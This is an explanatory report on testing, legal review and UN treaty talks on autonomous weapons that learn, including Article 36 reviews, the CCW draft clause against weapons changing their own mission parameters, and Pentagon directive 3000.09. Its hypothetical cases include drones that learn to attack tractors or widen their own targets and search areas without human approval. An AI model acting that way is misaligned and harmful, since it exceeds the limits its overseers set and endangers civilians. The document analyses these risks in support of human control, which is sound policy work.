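Even if the X-62A had completed all 21 test flights without a failure, its true failure rate could still be about one flight in eight.

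That figure is also too favourable, because the formula assumes one unchanged system under the same conditions. Engineers retrained the X-62A's agents daily, and the opponents changed from computer-generated aircraft to a real F-16. If seven versions had each flown three of the 21 flights, the bound for each would be 63%. A new version that has flown only once could still fail on most of its flights.

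Flight tests establish reliability slowly. Showing with 95% confidence that a system fails on fewer than 1% of flights takes 299 flights without a failure, or 473 flights if one fails. At the X-62A's rate of 21 flights in about ten months, 299 flights would take almost 12 years. Even a 1% failure rate may be too high, because a unit that flies 40 drones five times a day would average two failures a day.

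A simulator is much faster. If each simulated mission takes two minutes on one computer, 100 computers can complete 29,956 missions in ten hours. But the resulting bound applies only to simulated missions, and the tests will miss any fault that the simulator never triggers, like the escort drone's.

The formula also assumes that the tests are a fair sample of future missions, but an enemy looks for conditions in which the system fails, as KataGo's attackers did.

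### Retest, limit or freeze

Armed forces can retest every version, approve a limited range of changes in advance, or forbid learning during use.

Retesting suits systems that engineers retrain between missions, provided most tests take place in simulation. However, a bad version can pass by luck. Suppose a version must complete 299 simulated missions without a failure. A version that fails in 1% of missions still has a 5% chance of passing. If engineers produce a version this bad every night and fly the first one that passes, they will fly one after 20 nights on average. The officer who approves a version therefore needs to know how many earlier versions failed the test.

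Testers can reuse evidence from the old version of a system because a new version usually resembles it. Suppose the old version's failure rate is at most 0.1%, and a comparison shows that the new version acts differently in at most 2% of missions. Even if the new version failed every time it acted differently, its failure rate would be at most 2.1%. If testers then run 59 of those missions without a failure, the bound on the failure rate for such missions is 5%, and the bound for all missions falls to about 0.1% + 0.02 × 5% = 0.2%. Reaching the same bound with ordinary tests would take about 1,500 of them. This method gives little protection against an enemy who learns which missions belong to the 2% and arranges for more of them.

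Approving a range of changes in advance works well if the range is small. For example, if a radio has only two channels, engineers can test both and approve everything it might learn.

For a neural network, the limit has to apply to behaviour. The drone could carry 10,000 stored scenes and reject any update that changes its choice of target in more than 100 of them. Engineers would have to measure the change from the version that people tested. If they measured it from the previous update, 50 updates of 1% each could change the choice in half the scenes. The scenes also have to include the right objects, because a drone that begins to attack tractors would pass if none of the scenes contained a tractor.

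Medical device regulation offers a civilian precedent. The US Food and Drug Administration can authorise a device together with a plan that states what may change in its software and how the manufacturer will test the changes. The manufacturer can then release updates that fit the plan without a new application. Unlike military systems, however, medical software rarely faces an enemy who tries to manipulate its updates.

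Sahoo proposed in 2026 that armed forces continuously score the quality of human control during an operation. The figures in the proposal are illustrative.

Forbidding learning during use is the simplest option, and an army can check its own compliance. A program calculates a short digital fingerprint from all the adjustable numbers in the policy before take-off and again after landing. If even one number has changed in flight, the two fingerprints will almost certainly differ. But the rule has to specify which numbers count. The radio keeps its ratings as two numbers in working memory, so a fingerprint of the program file would not reflect anything it learned.

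For a weapon that chooses its own targets, freezing the policy is the safest of these options because the weapon then chooses targets using the same version that was tested. The drawback is that soldiers have to wait for the next update.

### When does a changed weapon count as new?

Lawyers have to approve weapons as well. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Each state chooses its own review method, no outside body checks the result, and states don't have to publish it. The United States and Türkiye have not joined the protocol, although US policy also requires legal reviews.

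Reviewers look at the weapon's design, test results and intended use, but they do not need perfect foresight. Singapore's delegate told the UN talks in September 2026, according to a UN transcript, that the legal standard is forward-looking and based on a weapon's normal, intended or expected use.

Article 36 doesn't specify how much a weapon must change before it counts as new. On a narrow reading, a drone that attacks armoured vehicles remains the same weapon as long as its purpose doesn't change, and a state need not repeat the review for every software update. On a broader reading, the drone's learned policy determines what it attacks, so changing that policy can matter more than fitting a new engine or warhead. The Red Cross's 2006 guide to legal reviews includes weapons that a state modifies after an earlier review, which supports the broader reading, but it doesn't specify which learned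 changes count as modifications.

The 18 December 2025 draft from the UN expert group on lethal autonomous weapons (the CCW GGE on LAWS) would have states review any modification with "a significant impact" on how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, or on its anticipated effects. Under this rule, a drone that began to attack tractors would need a new review even if its official purpose had not changed.

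But only tests can show whether an update had this effect. Changing a few numbers in a network might alter nothing, or it might add tractors to the system's targets. Deciding whether an update needs a review can therefore take almost as much work as the technical part of the review. A cautious state could presume that every update needs a review until a comparison with the approved version shows otherwise.

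Learning during use makes even this impossible, since the changes happen when no lawyer is present. Reviewers would have to assess in advance everything the weapon could learn during a mission. The December draft also prohibits using autonomous weapons if people can't anticipate and limit their effects in an attack as the law of war requires. This prohibition should apply to a drone over a town if nobody can tell what it might learn to attack. A weapon that learns while operating in a stretch of sea containing only enemy warships might still be lawful, because its possible effects remain limited.

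The draft only recommended legal reviews, testing and training. Acheson (2026) reports in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* that some participants at a January 2026 consultation objected, saying states should treat them as obligations. In March, Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, pointed out that Article 36 of Additional Protocol I already makes legal reviews a duty. By the last day of the September talks, the paragraph on reviews used the word "must". The United Nations transcript records Türkiye's statement that each state would conduct these reviews according to its own obligations, so states outside the protocol may see no new duty in the paragraph.

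### What the UN draft says about machine learning

In the December draft, the CCW GGE on LAWS also asks states to ensure that a weapon can't "significantly" change its own mission parameters unless a human intervenes. The clause expressly covers "real-time machine learning". The draft does not define mission parameters, but the preceding measure mentions types of target, duration, area and the number of engagements.

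The clause thus protects the limits that people set for a mission, but not the policy that acts within them. How much the clause covers depends on when the policy changes.

| When the policy changes | Does the clause apply? | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Never during use (fixed policy) | Only if the software can alter its own limits, for example by extending its search area | Faults that were there from the start |
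| Between missions | Hardly, because engineers who choose and load a new version are intervening | A new version that they did not examine properly |
| During use | Yes, if the learning significantly alters the mission parameters | New behaviour inside unchanged parameters |

The clause is mainly meant to restrict learning during use, but it still allows a good deal of it. A drone that learns better evasive manoeuvres complies, as most people would probably want. A drone that starts to classify tractors as armoured vehicles might also comply, because its orders still name armoured vehicles as the permitted target. A lawyer could argue that the new classification in effect changes the type of target. The draft does not settle the question, and a state that wanted to field such a weapon would choose the reading that permits it.

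The chair of the talks explained on the last day that a weapon does not count as autonomous under the text if the people planning or carrying out the attack have chosen a specific target or group of targets, such as a particular formation. The text does apply if they choose only a category and the weapon selects objects within it. The clause would therefore not restrict an interceptor that learns to pursue one missile chosen by its crew, but it would cover a drone looking for any tank in a valley.

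Acheson reports that some participants in the January consultation were worried about the word "significantly". They also pointed out that developers update AI systems continuously, and wanted the text to require new training and technical support after such changes.

The worry about "significantly" is justified, because the importance of a change depends on where it happens. Extending a drone's search area by 200 metres makes no difference in an empty desert, but in a town those 200 metres may contain a hospital. Unless the designers had fixed a threshold, the system would also have to judge whether its own change was significant before asking for permission. A rule that the software may never widen a limit would be easier to program and check. It could still let the weapon narrow its limits, for example by avoiding a village it has just detected.

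### How the clause changed in September 2026

A later draft limited the clause to weapons "active in an operational context". On 1 September 2026 the chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, proposed deleting those words. He explained that changes that a system makes and approves by itself are undesirable whether or not it is operating, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the talks.

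Deleting the restriction matters for retraining between missions. Suppose a computer at an air base retrains a drone every night, widens its list of targets and loads the result without human approval. The restricted clause might not apply because the drone is in a hangar, but the clause would apply without the restriction.

Türkiye wanted the deleted words restored. Its delegate argued that removing them would extend human authorisation to a weapon's whole life cycle, and that weapons need some autonomy to defend themselves, navigate safely and complete their missions under jamming or cyberattack. As an alternative, Türkiye suggested that a person could authorise either the modification or "the subsequent use of the modified system".

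This alternative amounts to retraining between missions, and preserves a real check, if an officer inspects what a drone has learned before authorising its use. But if a commander can authorise its use in advance, whatever it goes on to learn, there is nothing yet to inspect at the time of approval, and the clause would prohibit very little.

Human Rights Watch's statement from the same day, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), read the clause much more strictly, as an assurance that only a human can change the system's target and mission parameters.

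The United Nations transcript of 3 September shows that the chair had by then replaced "substantially", which he considered unhelpfully ambiguous, with "material". The new word is only a modest improvement. Lawyers often call a change material if it would have affected someone's decision. On that reading, the drone's new response to tractors is material, because the commander would not have approved it. But states could also measure materiality by how much a parameter changes, which would bring back the problem of the 200 metres.

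A version of the clause was still in the text on the last day, as paragraph 36(d). Türkiye then stated for the record that it did not read the paragraph as ruling out autonomous functions, including self-protection and navigation, within parameters a human had already authorised. It also declared that states need not share source code or training data. An army could therefore check the fingerprint of its own weapon's policy, but other states would have to rely on its report of the result.

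The drafts also lost a limit that machines can enforce well. The December version asked states to keep autonomous weapons within a defined perimeter and to use them only against military objects. On 1 September, Stop Killer Robots regretted the removal of this paragraph. The same day, the chair proposed deleting a reference to the number of engagements. Türkiye supported this because a fixed number is hard to apply to an operation with many coordinated weapons. Stop Killer Robots replied that a weapon with no limit on its attacks seemed neither lawful nor acceptable.

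### The November conference and the states' positions

The experts adopted their report by consensus on 4 September. They recommended that the treaty's review conference endorse the text and decide by consensus how to continue, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting.

Under the consensus rule, any of the 128 member states can block a decision. Jurist reports that on 21 November major military powers, including the United States and Russia, blocked a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. The conference instead told the experts to work out an instrument in 2027 and 2028. When the drafting ends, states will decide whether to make it a binding protocol or a voluntary framework. The Swiss government, whose ambassador presided, called this a "significant step forward".

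The United States favours voluntary norms. Its delegate argued in September that control and human judgement are ways to comply with the law of war and should not become legal standards themselves. He pointed out that automated controls in weapons have carried out human judgements for decades. *The Final Stretch Before the Finishing Line* (Varella, 2026), written from the campaigners' side, reports that in March the US delegation had suggested replacing "human control" with "good faith human judgement and care".

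The American argument fits ship-mounted guns such as Phalanx better than it fits learning weapons. Phalanx always applies its crew's preset limits in the same way, but a weapon that learns during use may change how it applies them.

Russia maintains that existing law fully covers autonomous weapons and sees no convincing argument for further restrictions. Its delegate told the preparatory meeting that such weapons could reduce the harm done in war. Russia accepts that human control is important but wants each state to choose what form that control takes. One state could then require approval for every update while another allowed learning throughout a mission, and both could say they kept human control.

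Austria warned at the same meeting that many national interpretations could undermine the law. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama together led the call for a binding protocol. Most governments at the November conference held that the existing laws of war were not designed for automated targeting decisions. Panama had argued in September that human control is also necessary to establish who is legally responsible when the use of an autonomous weapon violates the law. In August, Stop Killer Robots counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft, and by November it counted 98 that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

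The International Committee of the Red Cross also wants a treaty. Its delegate said on 1 September that the law requires people to control a weapon's effects in a specific attack, and the committee does not demand constant control over the machine. It does not consider this a new standard, because existing rules already require users to anticipate, direct and limit those effects. This requirement is easier to apply to a learning weapon than a general demand for supervision. An army would have to show that the effects will stay within what the commander expected, whatever the weapon learns before the next inspection.

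The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes two additional rules. The first would prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, because the committee finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which they would not create a significant risk of unlawful attacks, such as attacks on wounded or surrendering soldiers. The second would limit autonomous weapons to targeting objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. A tank's legal status seldom changes, but a civilian bus can become a lawful target while it carries troops and stop being one before the weapon strikes. Both rules would also reduce the damage a learned error could do, since a weapon that attacks only warships has fewer civilian objects to confuse with its targets than one that attacks vehicles or people.

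States' choice of words exaggerates their disagreement about constant supervision. Stop Killer Robots also told the September talks that control doesn't mean constant direct control. Much of the remaining dispute is about whether the listed measures are obligatory. The Red Cross insists that armed forces need all of them, including the one on mission parameters, even if the details vary. Canada does not regard them as obligations that all apply together, and Türkiye treats them as examples.

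The requirement that a weapon be understandable has changed repeatedly. An earlier draft dropped the line about predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable weapons, but the July 2026 draft report restored all four qualities, according to the Red Cross paper. The United Nations transcript for the afternoon of 3 September records Chile's regret that explainability no longer had the same standing as the other three. This change suits neural networks, because their developers can log every update and measure how reliably each version performs, but often can't explain why it chose one target over another.

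China addressed learning more directly than most states in a 2018 paper on autonomous weapons. The paper listed five characteristics of unacceptable autonomous weapons: they are lethal, they act without human control throughout their task, people cannot stop them once they have started, they kill regardless of conditions and targets, and they evolve by themselves. China used "evolve" to mean that the weapons learn from their environment and expand their abilities beyond what people expect.

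Readers usually take the definition to require all five characteristics, which makes it very narrow. An adaptive drone with a working off switch falls outside it, however much the drone learns. Few armed forces would want a weapon that meets all five conditions, so a ban on such weapons would restrict China very little. *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics*, an analysis from the Lieber Institute at West Point, finds that China's approach keeps a rhetorical commitment to human control but leaves ample room for interpretation. In September 2026, China supported further work on rules under the treaty, with a mandate that all states could accept.

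### What the Pentagon requires after a change

Until at least 2028, national rules will therefore matter more than the UN text. The January 2023 version of Pentagon directive 3000.09 does not forbid learning during use. It requires realistic tests against opponents who adapt, and any changes made after a weapon passes its initial operational tests must be verified and tested again. Engineers repeat earlier tests on the changed software to check that its safety features still work, and they look for new operating states, such as a new mode of attack. The Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, gives machine learning as an example of a change that requires new tests.

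The directive also requires senior officials to review many autonomous weapons twice, once before formal development and again before fielding. A variant of an approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, operating environment or targets differ substantially from the approved ones. "Substantially" raises the same difficulty as "significantly" in the UN draft, although here Pentagon officials decide, and they can at least ask for test results.

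These rules fit retraining between missions well. If they applied strictly to learning during use, the weapon would have to stop after each relevant change and wait for new tests. A developer might avoid this by showing that the original tests covered the whole range of possible changes, which is possible for the radio with two channels but would be very hard for a neural network that selects targets.

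The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. Some weapons are exempt from it altogether, including those that apply non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as some forms of electronic attack. This exemption covers part of the field in which learning during use is most plausible. It is defensible for a jammer that chooses among a few tested signals, but harder to defend for one that invents its own. The directive's testing requirements still apply to exempt jammers, but the most senior officials do not have to see the results.

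### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A company can also limit how its software is used. Anthropic, the US developer of the language model Claude, prohibited using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and for fully autonomous weapons without human oversight. In early 2026 the Pentagon pressed the company to change these terms. Varella's March report describes what followed.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused. He said the most advanced AI systems were "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons" and that the necessary oversight mechanisms did not exist. The government then designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label that can exclude a company from military contracts. A few hours later OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. The US military still kept using Claude in its war with Iran, and in March it reportedly planned to continue until it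 could phase the model out.

Although the dispute was about autonomy rather than weapons that learn during use, it shows that a supplier can affect how far earlier tests remain valid. When a company releases a new version of its model, the armed forces have to test it again, just as they would after retraining a drone overnight. If they switch to another company's model, they can learn very little about it from tests of the old one. A political dispute can force this switch in the middle of a war, when there is least time for tests.

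Company terms are a weak substitute for public rules because a government can look for another supplier, as the Pentagon did within hours, and a company can change its terms. But a developer may know of weaknesses in its model that a military customer would need years to find, so its refusal can be useful evidence about the model's reliability.

OpenAI's contract reportedly states that its system will not independently direct autonomous weapons where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". This clause protects people only as far as the government's own rules do. The US delegation in Geneva denies that human control is a legal standard, while the standard in directive 3000.09 is "appropriate levels of human judgment". Read literally, the contract might therefore rule out very few weapons, and the Pentagon could reduce that number further by changing its policy.
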